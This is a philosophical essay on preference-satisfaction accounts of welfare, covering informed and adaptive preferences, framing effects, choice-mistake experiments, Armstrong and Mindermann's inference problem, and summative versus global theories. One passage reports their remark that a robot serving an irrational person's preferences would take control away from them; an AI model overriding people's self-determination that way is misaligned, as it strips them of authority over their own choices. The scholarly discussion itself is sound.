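Sidgwick turned to idealization partly because he lamented that the objects of our strongest desires often turn to "dust and ashes" once we have them. Heathwood instead requires a person to go on wanting the thing while he is getting it. In his example, someone sees a late-night advertisement and longs for a vacuum cleaner attachment that cuts hair. If he has lost interest by the time it arrives, he gains nothing. If he is delighted with it, he is better off, unless he broke his budget to buy it.

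How much the two answers differ in Paul's case depends on whether he would still crave the pie if he learned about the allergy. If he would lose the craving completely, an informed-preference theorist will count nothing in favor of the pie, and going without is better by 14 instead of 8. This seems to overlook the strong craving Paul has now, while he doesn't know about the allergy. If his host can make a cherry-flavored pie without cherries, that craving gives her a reason to do so. If an informed Paul would still crave the pie, both answers produce the same numbers. Heathwood considers it an advantage of his reply that it works in both cases.

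If Paul's craving were much stronger, Heathwood's sum could conflict with Paul's informed preference. A craving of strength 20 would outweigh the 14 on the other side, so the sum would imply that the pie was good for Paul overall. Yet Paul might still prefer to refuse it, knowing all the facts. As with Jack's urge to smoke, the sum looks wrong if 20 only measures how hard the craving is to resist. If 20 reflects how much Paul would give up for the pie on reflection, he would presumably eat it even when informed, and accept the consequences.

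Informed-preference theorists and Heathwood also disagree about errors that do no further harm. Harsanyi observes that we acquire many preferences through a largely unconscious process of learning. Someone who had good reason to resent a bad teacher may, years later, dislike a stranger because the stranger's accent reminds him of that teacher. Suppose this makes him want to eat lunch at a different table, with strength 3, and nothing else is at stake. If he would lose the dislike once he understood its origin, informed-preference theorists will give his preference no weight, while Heathwood will give it a weight of 3. On the narrow question of what is good for this person, Heathwood seems closer to the truth, since the person will enjoy his lunch more at the other table.

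But this doesn't show that anyone else has to find him a table. Heathwood thinks that if something would be good for a person, that person has a reason to bring it about, but this doesn't by itself give everyone else a reason to do so. Other people's reasons depend on whether the outcome is good, which may depend on things like what people deserve as well as on how well off they are. So one can accept that every satisfied desire benefits the person who has it and still think that others may give some of those benefits less weight.

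False beliefs can also hide the fact that a desire has been frustrated. Suppose a composer has a desire of strength 8 that her friends admire her music. She believes that they do, but they make fun of it in private. She feels as satisfied as if the admiration were real, but her desire is unfulfilled, so the formula gives 0 without any idealization. Harsanyi similarly says that people do not want to live in a fool's paradise. He lets a person's own informed preferences determine how much weight her mistaken pleasures should get, and expects them to get less than pleasures that rest on the truth.

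Heathwood does not think his reply settles the matter in favor of actual desires. He says the simple theory he defends is probably false anyway, because it counts desires about remote matters, such as a wish for the recovery of a stranger met once on a train.

### A more modest kind of information

Fumagalli tries to keep the benefits of idealization without requiring an all-knowing advisor. He distinguishes between the preferences people happen to have, those they can form with accurate information and considered judgment, and those they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He defends only theories that appeal to the second kind, and calls those that appeal to the third untenable. He uses "informed" in a weaker sense than Harsanyi, whom he cites as an example of the most demanding view. On his account, preferences can count even if they are incompletely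 informed and partly inconsistent, and how much information they need may vary with the person and the choice.

One of the objections Fumagalli answers comes from the economist Robert Sugden and his colleagues. They argue that if informed preferences already exist inside people, there should be psychological evidence of an inner rational agent who has them, and they find none. If the preferences are merely hypothetical, they think it is unclear why we should learn much from them about an actual person's welfare. Fumagalli replies that we can state the conditions preferences must meet without supposing that people contain an inner agent whose preferences meet them.

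He illustrates this with the work of the economist Douglas Bernheim, who ranks one option above another if people never choose the second when they could have the first. When someone's choices conflict, Bernheim does not rank the options unless some of the choices are mistakes. He counts a choice as a mistake if it relies on a description of the options that conflicts with the information available to the person, and the person would choose differently without that error.

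Under Bernheim's definition, Paul's choice of the pie might count as a mistake if his medical records include an allergy test. But if nothing available to him suggests that he has an allergy, he has described his options as well as his information allows, and the definition does not count his choice as a mistake. As with Brandt's established facts, a weaker information requirement is easier to apply but protects people from fewer mistakes. Fumagalli's formulation can cover Paul if we include the preferences he could form after someone told him about the allergy.

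Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson reject the search for the right conditions because they hold that a person's preferring one thing to another never makes it better for her. On their view, preferences are useful as evidence of what is good for people when those people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do it. Paul's craving therefore has no weight of its own, and it is poor evidence of what is good for him because he is a bad judge of this pie.

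Fumagalli replies that we often can't tell whether preferences are reliable evidence of welfare without a theory of welfare. Hausman thinks common knowledge is enough, such as the knowledge that health and enjoyment are generally good for people. This suffices for judging an allergic reaction, which is bad on any plausible theory. Fumagalli's point is stronger in the many cases where theories of welfare conflict.

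His positive argument for requiring information may be open to Enoch's question about the watch. He writes that satisfying well-informed preferences tends to bring people higher welfare payoffs than satisfying ill-informed ones. If welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, it is odd to recommend satisfying them because doing so tends to produce welfare. He can avoid this by understanding the payoffs as progress towards people's own goals, as he does in some of his examples. But then much of the case against acting on ill-informed preferences is that they get in the way of other things the person wants, and Heathwood would agree.

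### Replacing a preference

If we discounted Paul's craving, we would lower its weight from 6 to, say, 2, and it would still count in favor of the pie. Idealization instead replaces it with a preference for going without the pie, and the new preference may carry more weight than the old one. For example, a man who finds a lump under his arm and thinks it is a cyst might have a preference of strength 1 for seeing a doctor. If he knew it was a tumor, that preference would have strength 10. His ignorance gives us a reason to give his interest in an appointment more weight than he does.

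People with many false beliefs do not get less weight overall. We would correct their preferences as we would anyone else's, and the agent multiplier stays at 1. But we can fairly ask how much of the person is left after the corrections. With Paul, we can find out by telling him the truth. He will probably put down his fork, and he will then actually prefer to go without the pie.

Cases are harder when most of someone's life rests on a false belief. Suppose that Agnes, who is 60, has been a nun since she was 20, and suppose for the sake of argument that there is no God. Nobody can satisfy her desire to please God, so the p of that desire is 0. But over forty years she has also come to love the singing, the garden and the company of the other sisters for their own sake. A fully informed Agnes might have left at 25 and want none of these things. If we gave the actual Agnes what the fully informed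 Agnes wants, such as an apartment in the city and a circle of skeptical friends, we would make Griffin's mistake with the caviar on a much larger scale.

Railton's advisor might well leave Agnes where she is, since he considers what the move would be like for someone with her attachments. Heathwood would reach the same result by adding up what she wants now and what she will want later. The preferences of a fully informed Agnes seem to matter only to the extent that the actual Agnes could come to share them, and at 60 she might not recognize them as hers. This is Rosati's worry about authority, and it gets stronger as the corrections get larger.

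### Preferences adapted to narrow options

People sometimes stop wanting things because they can't have them. Philosophers call the results adaptive preferences, and the standard example is the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster (1982), in *Sour Grapes*, asks why satisfying wants should be the criterion of justice when a process that preempts the choice may have shaped the wants themselves. A utilitarian can say that the fox loses nothing if someone else gets the grapes, because he doesn't want them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he was convinced he would never get any, so it is hard to justify leaving him out by appealing to his preferences.

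The same thing can happen when governments decide whom to help. Suppose a government can afford to bring clean water to only one of two villages. People in the first village had a working pump until last year and want a new one with strength 9. People in the second have always carried water from a dirty stream and want a pump with strength 2. If the government gives the pump to the village that wants it more, the people who have been deprived longest will go without because they are used to being deprived.

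Martha Nussbaum made cases like this central to *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes malnourished women in India who lacked reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government program encouraged them to see it differently. She concludes that we can't work out what people are owed just by asking what they prefer, and defends a list of things that every person should be able to do and be. Her view is primarily about what people are owed, and it would hold even if the women's lives were going well judged by their own desires.

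A preference-satisfaction theorist can explain part of what is wrong with the allocation. The villagers' desire for a pump is probably instrumental, so we should not have been comparing 9 with 2. They also want their children to be healthy and their backs not to hurt, and they may want these things as much as people in the other village do. If so, and if a pump would help both villages equally, they have an equal case for it. If they don't realize that the stream is making their children ill, they have an ordinary false belief, and the theorist can correct for it either by idealizing their preferences or by appealing to their desire for healthy children.

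Cases in which the ends themselves have adapted are harder to explain. A woman who has never had any say in her family's decisions may no longer want one, even for its own sake, and even if she isn't ignorant of any relevant fact. Heathwood argues, in discussing artificially aroused desires, that an objectionable origin is not enough to make a desire defective. He thinks the only sense we can make of calling such a desire inauthentic is that it conflicts with many of the person's other desires. His theory therefore implies that the woman loses nothing by having no say, unless this frustrates other desires she has. Many people will find this hard to accept, but someone who accepts it can still think that her family treats her unjustly.

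Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, takes no stand on whether the typical examples are troubling, but argues that if they are, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. Harmless cases make this plausible. A teenager who isn't good enough for professional soccer may train as a physiotherapist and come to prefer it. Her preference has adapted to her options as much as the fox's has, and nobody thinks it should count for less. If the woman's acceptance of her silence should count for less, there must be another reason, perhaps the injustice that narrowed her options or the value of having a say. Those who think it is bad for her to have no say would presumably think so even if she had grown up with every opportunity to speak.

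Eftekhari (2021), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, replies that some adaptation involves a peculiar error in reasoning, in which people change the content of the reasons behind their new preference. Suppose a woman has always wanted interesting work, meaning work that makes her think. After several rejections, she takes a dull job and tells herself it is more interesting than the ones she didn't get, because she now counts free evenings as part of what makes a job interesting. She still gives "interesting" as her reason, but she no longer means what she originally cared about.

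If Eftekhari is right, idealization can correct preferences like hers as it corrects other errors, because a preference is informed only if the person makes full use of her information as well as having it. The correction would apply only to some adaptive preferences, and Eftekhari claims only that these are irrational at first sight. It would not apply to the physiotherapist, who still thinks soccer would have been more exciting and is happy with her work for other reasons.

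## Inconsistent choices and doubt about what the agent wants

Paul would stop eating if someone told him about his allergy, but other people contradict themselves even when they have all the relevant facts. Omar has lung cancer and has to choose between surgery and radiotherapy. Surgery gives him a better chance of being alive in five years, but some patients die during or soon after the operation. His surgeon tells him that 90 out of 100 patients survive the operation, and he chooses surgery. A week later, before treatment has begun, another doctor tells him that 10 out of 100 patients die from it, and he chooses radiotherapy.

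Psychologists call this a framing effect, because Omar's choice depends on how someone describes the options, even when they are the same. He has chosen X over Y and Y over X. We can't correct him by giving him more information, since each doctor's sentence implies the other. Both times he did what he thought best, so he isn't weak-willed either.

Omar contradicts himself about his treatment, but he still has preferences worth counting. Most of what he wants is the same in both weeks. He wants to live, he dreads dying on the operating table, and he wants to be at his daughter's wedding in June. His contradiction gives us no reason to lower the c or the s of any of these desires, because it concerns only how he trades them off. To include that trade-off in the sum, we need to know which treatment he prefers and how strongly, and his choices support two different answers.

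### Ranking only what people never reverse

As an illustration, Fumagalli uses the ranking from Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008). Under this ranking, X is unambiguously better than Y for someone if she never chooses Y when both are available.

To apply the rule, we have to separate the options from the circumstances in which people choose between them, which Bernheim and Rangel call ancillary conditions. Examples are the order of a list, the option people get if they do nothing, and an arbitrary number someone has just mentioned. One way to identify these conditions is to imagine someone else choosing on the person's behalf. If a planner has to give someone a red car or a green one, he can ask which she would choose, because color means the same thing whoever chooses. But whether a doctor said "survive" or "die" is part of how Omar chooses, and he won't live with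 it afterwards. We could make Omar consistent by treating "surgery after hearing about survivors" and "surgery after hearing about deaths" as different options, but then we could learn nothing from his choices about an operation that someone else arranged for him.

Suppose Omar could also refuse all treatment but never does, whichever doctor he talks to. Under the rule, surgery and radiotherapy are both better for him than nothing, and neither is better than the other. If he is unconscious and the hospital can offer only surgery, the rule still favors operating, despite his inconsistent choices between the two treatments.

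If someone picks an option in circumstances that count, the rule ranks no other available option above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs. They also prove that the ranking never goes in a circle, however erratic the choices are. Suppose Theo chooses soup over salad, salad over pasta, and pasta over soup, but takes soup when all three are on the menu. If we ranked the dishes by his choices between two, we could move him from pasta to salad to soup and back to pasta, claiming an improvement each time. Under the rule, soup still ranks above salad and salad above pasta. But he has chosen both pasta and soup when the other was available, so the rule doesn't rank that pair and the ranking has no circle.

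More inconsistency leaves more pairs unranked. Suppose Theo is also choosing between four holidays, which make six pairs. If he orders them the same way every time, the rule ranks all six pairs. If a second brochure makes him swap the city and the beach, which were next to each other in his order, the rule ranks five. If a third brochure reverses his whole order, the rule ranks none. A new circumstance can remove rankings but can't add any, because the rule ranks a pair only if he never reverses his choice between the two.

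Inconsistent choices can leave more or less doubt about what someone prefers. In Bernheim and Rangel's treatment of anchoring, an arbitrary number influences what people choose. Suppose the most Wen would pay for a bottle of wine varies from $14 to $16, depending on which number she has just seen. Under their rule, the bottle is unambiguously better for her than $13, and $17 is unambiguously better than the bottle. If the range were $5 to $50, the rule would not rank the bottle against most realistic prices. As the range shrinks, the ranking approaches that of an ordinary consistent buyer.

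If someone breaks the bottle, Wen loses something worth at least $5 to her on any evidence we have, and $51 would more than make up for it. Her inconsistency makes the bottle's value less certain but doesn't move it toward zero, so her lack of a stable price is no reason to count her loss at half.

The rule has other problems. It ranks options without measuring how strongly the agent prefers one to another, so it can't supply the s that the formula needs. If we set s to zero for an unranked pair, anyone else's slightest preference will decide between the two options. Omar's brother-in-law, for example, would like him to have surgery because that hospital has better parking. It would be absurd to let this decide Omar's treatment, since Omar cares a great deal about it and has only failed to settle on one.

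Respecting every choice also means respecting those people make when confused or manipulated. Bernheim and Rangel concede that choices across every conceivable situation might conflict so much that they would be almost useless as a guide. They therefore let an analyst exclude some choices if he gives his reasons, but such reasons are often disputed. Suppose someone orders fruit when she books a dinner a day ahead, then switches to cake at the table. One analyst will ignore the switch because temptation caused it, while another will ignore the original order because nobody properly appreciates a cake a day in advance. Bernheim and Rangel think that patterns of choice can't resolve this disagreement.

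### Removing the mistakes

Many economists are less cautious and ask what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. These economists treat departures from standard rational choice theory as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences that the mistakes have hidden. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this approach preference purification and argue that it implicitly treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

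Fumagalli replies that we can set conditions on preferences without supposing that anyone inside the person meets them. This works well for Paul, because we know what to replace his ignorance with. It is harder to say what should replace Omar's susceptibility to wording. If a doctor tells him that 90 patients survive and 10 die, and he picks surgery, he has chosen under a third description. That choice reveals what he wanted all along only if he already had an exact attitude to a 10% risk of early death, which the other two descriptions obscured, and he may never have had one.

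*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. It argues that an account based on structural rationality doesn't need an inner rational agent, because we can ask how Omar's attitudes would have to change to be coherent even if no part of him has done the reasoning. But coherence alone doesn't determine which treatment he should get, since he would be equally coherent if he always chose surgery or always chose radiotherapy. His other desires may help. If he cares much more about seeing his grandchildren grow up than about how he dies, surgery fits better with the rest of what he wants. If those desires are evenly balanced, purification supports both treatments, as his choices did.

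Hausman has less need to posit a hidden preference, because he treats preferences only as evidence of what is good for people. *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), a reply to his comments, acknowledges that he does not fully endorse the approach it criticizes. When someone's choices conflict, Hausman can treat them as poor evidence and look for better evidence, such as what the two treatments are like for people in Omar's condition. He would then judge Omar's welfare without claiming to know what Omar really prefers.

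### Letting people judge their own contradictions

We can also ask people which of their conflicting choices they regard as the mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 subjects, mainly students at Ohio State University, using six standard rules of rational choice. One rule is transitivity, which Theo breaks when he chooses between two dishes at a time. Another is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that if you pick an option from three, you also pick it when one of the others is removed. A third, dominance, requires you to take the lottery with better chances of large prizes.

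The experiment had three stages. Subjects first saw each rule as a diagram with colored circles standing for lotteries, and decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves. They then made 33 choices between lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because people often break the rules when making them. Finally, whenever a subject had broken a rule she had endorsed, she saw the rule and her choices side by side. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither. One randomly selected decision determined her payment, so she had a reason to take them all seriously.

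To check whether people would accept any rule an experimenter offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to choose C over A. Subjects endorsed the standard rules about 85% of the time and the opposite rules about 11% of the time. But those who endorsed a rule still broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had preferred to choose for themselves, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

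In 468 cases, someone had broken a standard rule she endorsed. Subjects changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of these cases, dropped the rule in 13%, left the contradiction in place in 37%, and did something else in 3%. So when they resolved a conflict, they sided with the rule about 80% of the time, compared with 36% for the opposite rules. Many people seem to regard some of their inconsistent choices as errors by their own standards.

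The totals combine rules with very different results. Subjects changed their choices to follow the independence of irrelevant alternatives in 78% of cases, but to follow dominance in only 29%, even though they endorsed dominance most often. They may have rejected what dominance required in those lotteries, or they may not have understood how it applied to them. Some may just have been tired. In a version where choosing for oneself cost $1, subjects left 33% of their first contradictions unresolved and 65% of their last.

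An online follow-up with 500 people gives more reason for caution. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested only one of the rules, independence, which says that if you prefer one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery should not change your preference. Participants who had broken this rule changed their choices to fit it in 31% of cases and dropped it in 24%. The figures were similar, at 31% and 22%, for people who had endorsed the opposite rule, which is senseless. Participants with low scores on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to change their choices to fit independence than to drop it, while high scorers were about equally likely to do either. Some of these revisions may show only that people will go along with a rule when told they have broken it.

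Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design favored the rules. A standard rule may look better than it is when shown next to a senseless opposite, and nothing in the original display suggested why anyone might want to break it. They ran a modified version with 237 subjects and four rules, without the opposite rules, and showed subjects how the prizes in each pair of lotteries lined up. In one problem, lottery A pays €30 with a 20% chance and €9 with a 42% chance. Lottery B is the same, except that the chance of €9 is only 38%. Under the dominance rule, everyone should choose A. But a single random number determines the prizes of both lotteries, and for 20 of the 100 possible numbers, A pays nothing while B pays €30. Someone who would hate to miss out on €30 that way may prefer B.

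Subjects could then revise all their choices, including those that had followed the rules. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and following it, and intentional if she ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About a quarter of the response patterns fell into one of these two groups, and about 70% of those were intentional. For dominance, however, mistakes and intentional violations were roughly equal in number.

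This does not quite contradict the earlier result, because Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had endorsed a rule, while Herweg and colleagues also counted those who never had. But it shows that the proportion of mistakes depends heavily on whom we ask and how we present the choice. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on one of the rules, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They confirm that people want to follow the standard rules, but find that they regard violations as mistakes only for that rule and transitivity. They suggest that people may fail to recognize violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out.

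If a subject disowns one of her choices, that is good evidence that it did not show what she wanted, and we should go by her revised choice. This changes only the strength we assign to that preference. If she stands by a choice because she dreads regret, she may not have been inconsistent. She cares about what she might have won as well as what she wins, so an observer who lists only the prizes leaves out part of what she is choosing between.

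### Telling wants apart from bad planning

Subjects in these experiments can say what they meant, but often we can observe only behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no amount of behavior is enough by itself to establish what a person wants. Their paper concerns machine learning systems that try to infer human goals from behavior, but the argument applies to any observer. They represent a person as two parts. One is a set of wants, which scores each action in each situation. The other is a planner, which turns the scores into actions and contains all the person's errors and biases. An observer sees only the actions and must infer both parts from them.

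Omar's two choices are enough to show the problem. Each row of the table gives scores for surgery and radiotherapy after each description, and a way of choosing that, with those scores, leads to both choices.

| Explanation | Scores after "90 survive" | Scores after "10 die" | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | surgery 1, radiotherapy 0 | surgery 1, radiotherapy 0 | takes the higher score, unless someone mentions deaths |
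| False comfort | surgery 0, radiotherapy 1 | surgery 0, radiotherapy 1 | takes the higher score, unless someone mentions survivors |
| Perfect rationality | surgery 1, radiotherapy 0 | surgery 0, radiotherapy 1 | always takes the higher score |
| Perversity | surgery −1, radiotherapy 0 | surgery 0, radiotherapy −1 | always takes the lower score |
| Indifference | both 0 | both 0 | responds to the first description with surgery and to the second with radiotherapy, whatever he wants |

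A friend should steer the patient toward surgery if fear explains his behavior, and toward radiotherapy if false comfort does. If he is perfectly rational, she should leave him alone, because he wants surgery when people talk about survivors and radiotherapy when they talk about deaths. Watching him for longer will not help, because we can extend each explanation to cover whatever he does next. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if an observer knows in advance what the person would do in every possible situation, any set of wants still fits that behavior, given a suitable planner.

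When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any complete explanation of Omar lets us work out his behavior, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behavior. But adding a few words to that description, such as "and he wants to do exactly that" or "and he doesn't care", gives a complete explanation. The last three rows are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. Simplicity gives us no reason to prefer fear or false comfort, and probably counts against both.

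By preferring simple explanations, we can't even determine whether someone wants a thing or its opposite. We can take any sensible explanation, reverse every score, and have the planner aim for the lowest score instead of the highest. The behavior stays the same and the description is hardly any longer. So simplicity can't distinguish a man who wants to live and plans fairly well from one who wants to die and plans very badly.

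The proofs depend on the programming language used to measure the length of a description, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation has a very short description. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which simple operations, such as reversing a score, have short descriptions. They prove that the strange explanations are among the simplest, but they give only informal arguments that the sensible one is more complicated, and they label that claim a conjecture.

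People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned by observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Most of us assume that Omar doesn't care about his doctor's choice of words for its own sake, which rules out the third row. That assumption may well be right, but it doesn't come from observing his choices.

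Examining how a person makes decisions might help show what they want. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is betting confidently. She may stay in because she wants his money and is relying on the odds, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and judges from his manner that he has the winning cards. If we could read the procedure she follows, we could see whether she consults the cards or Bob's face. But we would still have to know which part of the procedure represents the cards, which is much harder with a brain than with a labeled computer program.

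This result is no reason to give irrational people less weight than others. The perverse and indifferent explanations fit a perfectly consistent person's choices as well as they fit Omar's, so if this doubt justified a discount, it would justify one for everybody. But people who plan badly are more vulnerable to interference. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that a robot that best served such a person's preferences would take control away from them, and that their framework does not yet capture self-determination. If we are confident that fear explains Omar's second choice, the sum will favor booking the surgery over his objections. Whether anyone may do that depends on his authority, which the scores do not include.

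Researchers have also tested whether language models choose consistently enough for us to credit them with preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models less often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and their choices fitted a single scale of value better. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), found that the preferences models expressed were unstable when the format of the questions changed. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would leave many such pairs unranked. Even consistent choices would not settle whether a model has preferences, since a program that always gives the same answer fits the last row of Omar's table as well as any other row.

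### Values that take a long time to describe

Suppose we are sure that fear is the right explanation of Omar's choice. According to the table, he takes the higher score unless someone mentions deaths, but a full account would also have to include how much the mention of deaths affects him, whether it matters who says it, and whether the effect is the same when he is buying a car. Armstrong and Mindermann make this point about anchoring. Besides knowing that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, we would need to know how large the influence is for each person and product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

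People judge one another's rationality so easily that they may not notice how much information they are using. They also disagree in these judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and a study in which people changed their minds about which of two answers was rational after hearing an argument for one of them. What people say about their own values can depend on the order of the questions. So any account of Omar reflects whoever wrote it as well as Omar himself.

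This evidence is mostly about how long it takes to describe people's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann note that writers in several fields have also argued that human values are themselves complex, so no short formula captures what people want. "Omar wants to live as long as possible" is short, but it gives the wrong answer if he would spend the extra years in constant pain, if he would not recognize his family, or if the treatment required taking someone else's kidney without consent. We can add a clause for each exception, but we would probably keep finding more.

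Inconsistent choices and long descriptions of what an agent wants make each other harder to deal with. Tomasik's aliens want only to compute digits of pi, so if one of them writes down a wrong digit, we know it has made a mistake. But if Nora sends back a cup of tea, she may be in a bad mood, or the tea may have failed a condition nobody thought to list. Surprising behavior is good evidence of an error when an agent's ends are simple, but weaker evidence when they are complicated, because we may have misunderstood what the agent wants.

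An observer can be good at understanding each part of what a person wants and still have a fair chance of misunderstanding the whole. If we are 95% sure that we have understood each of ten conditions on what someone wants, and our errors are independent, the probability that we have understood all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. Real cases will differ, because missing a condition may not matter much and one mistake can make others more likely.

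We usually do better than this because we don't learn the conditions one by one. A waiter knows without asking that Nora doesn't want arsenic in her tea, because he doesn't want any in his. He is more likely to misjudge what a customer wants if their religion or medical history differs from his own. A long description of what someone wants is therefore less of a problem when the observer already wants most of the same things. If two people have equally complicated values and equally strong desires, the one who resembles the decision-makers will usually be easier for them to understand.

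### How doubt reduces influence

Doubt about what someone wants can reduce her influence over a decision even if we give her preferences full weight. Suppose Grace can't speak after a stroke. She nods when a nurse asks whether she would like the window open at night, and also when he asks whether she would like it closed. She has a strong preference, of strength 10, but the nurse has to guess from her expression what it is.

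Suppose the nurse is 95% sure that Grace wants the window open. If we count a frustrated preference as a loss equal in size to the gain from satisfying it, opening the window has an expected value for Grace of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. If he is only 60% sure, the value is 6 − 4 = 2. Pearl, in the next bed, clearly wants the window closed, at strength 5. The nurse should therefore open it if he is 95% sure and close it if he is 60% sure. The break-even point is 75%, since 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5.

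As in Dorothy's case, a low agent multiplier (here 0.2) would give the same result, but asking would not change it. If the nurse finds a letter board that Grace can use to spell out an answer, we can calculate the value of asking. If he is 60% sure that Grace wants the window open but closes it without asking, the expected total is 5 for Pearl minus 2 for Grace, or 3. If he asks first, there is a 60% chance that he learns Grace wants it open and opens it, for a total of 10 − 5 = 5. There is a 40% chance that she wants it closed, in which case both women get what they want and the total is 15. The expected total with asking is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9, so the letter board adds 6.

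With the multiplier at 0.2, the board would be worth nothing, because the nurse would close the window whatever Grace spelled out. If we give her preferences full weight, the reason to ask gets stronger the more often the decision recurs. If the same question came up on thirty nights and her answer stayed the same, the board would be worth 180.

Giving Grace's preferences full weight may not be much comfort to her if nobody finds a letter board. While it is unclear what she wants, she will lose every night to Pearl, and to anyone else whose wants are easier to read. A preference utilitarian can reply that closing the window is the best the nurse can do with what he knows. People who think in terms of claims may add that others owe Grace a serious attempt to understand her, even if the utilitarian sum doesn't justify the effort.

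The probabilities also depend on who is estimating them. Another nurse might see the same nods and be 95% sure, because she makes different assumptions about what people in Grace's position usually want. An observer who finds Grace's answers tiresome could persuade himself to lower his estimate to 60% and believe he was only being careful.

These calculations assume that Grace has a preference that the nurse can discover. Omar may not have one, in which case it would be misleading to say that there is a 60% chance that he prefers surgery. His doctors can show him both descriptions and give him time. If he settles on one treatment, he has a preference from then on, whether or not he had one before. If he keeps changing his mind, Bernheim and Rangel's rule still ranks both treatments above doing nothing, so his doctors have a reason not to let the indecision go on until neither treatment will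 work.

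## Counting the desires of an agent who wants many things

Tomasik's Chris cares about nothing except building domino towers, and he wants to build one in the village hall. Mira wants the hall for her choir, and only one of them can have it. She has nine other desires, including finishing a novel, learning Portuguese and seeing her brother stay sober, and these don't depend on the hall or on each other. Each of her ten desires is as strong as his one. Both know the facts and choose consistently.

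We might think that Mira counts for more than Chris, because more things matter to her. We might also think that her choir should count for less than his tower, because she would still have nine other things to live for and he would have none.

### Adding up desires or judging a whole life

On a summative theory, we measure how well a person's life goes by adding up their satisfied desires, weighted by strength, and subtracting the frustrated ones. Suppose Chris has one desire and Mira has ten, each of strength 10. If they both get everything they want, his total is 10 and hers is 100.

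We can't avoid this result by ignoring strength. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, consider one theory that counts satisfied desires and another that takes the percentage satisfied. Both imply that someone who badly wants a good job and would quite like a new bicycle is equally well off getting either one. We could instead measure satisfied desires as a percentage of total desire strength, so that Chris and Mira both reach 100% when they get everything they want. But then Mira could raise her score just by ceasing to want things she can't have.

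A summative theory also needs a way to count someone's desires. Mira's desire for the choir might be a single desire of strength 10, or separate desires for the singing, the company and the walk home, with strengths of 5, 3 and 2. How we count them makes no difference as long as the separate strengths add up to the strength of the single desire.

Desires that people pick up in passing are more of a problem. *Which Desires are Relevant to Well-Being?* discusses Lois, a character invented by the philosopher Fred Feldman. At a museum, she overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and thinks she wouldn't want that either. If we measure strength by what she would choose, this desire is extremely strong, and it is certain to be satisfied. Yet overhearing the remark didn't make her better off. Heathwood's solution is to count only what genuinely attracts or repels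 a person, which excludes this desire because Lois has no feelings about dinosaurs. Similarly, an outcome doesn't add to Mira's total just because she would choose it if asked.

A global theory counts only desires about one's life as a whole, or about some part of it considered as a whole. Chris may most want a life of building towers, while Mira may most want one that combines music, writing and family. Her preference gets no extra weight for the number of desires that life would satisfy. If she would rather do three things well than ten in a hurry, then on a global theory we should help her do three.

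### Parfit's drug

Parfit argued for global theories by imagining that he offers you an addictive drug. You would wake each morning wanting an injection. The desire, the injection and its after-effects would be neither pleasant nor painful. The desire would become extremely painful if it went unsatisfied for an hour, but Parfit promises ample supplies. You would otherwise spend your days as you do now.

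Suppose Mira accepts. Every morning she wants the drug at strength 10 and gets it, but she also wishes at strength 4 that she were not addicted. If a frustrated desire counts as a loss, she gains 6 a day, or 6 × 365 × 40 = 87,600 over 40 years, compared with 100 for everything else she wants.

The comparison is lopsided because it counts the drug every morning and the novel only once. Heathwood notes that desire theorists disagree about whether a desire's duration matters. But counting the novel every day too doesn't solve the problem, because Mira's original desires would then contribute up to 100 a day and the drug would still add 6.

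A global theory need not count the injections. If Mira would rather live without the addiction, she is better off refusing. But a global theory has trouble with self-sacrifice. In another case from *Which Desires are Relevant to Well-Being?*, a trolley is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a track where it will kill only you. You pull the lever because you most want the five to live. A global theory seems to imply that dying was the best outcome for you. On a summative theory, your death can count as a sacrifice because it left unsatisfied all the desires you would have satisfied later.

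It is also unclear why a desire about one's whole life should always prevail over the desires within it. Heathwood cites Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer for this objection and adds that some beings have no desires about their lives as a whole. A mouse wants food and warmth but has no view about what sort of life to lead. Asking what it would want if it could form such a view may not help, because a mouse that could compare whole lives might want very different things. Giving those things to an ordinary mouse would be like giving Griffin caviar.

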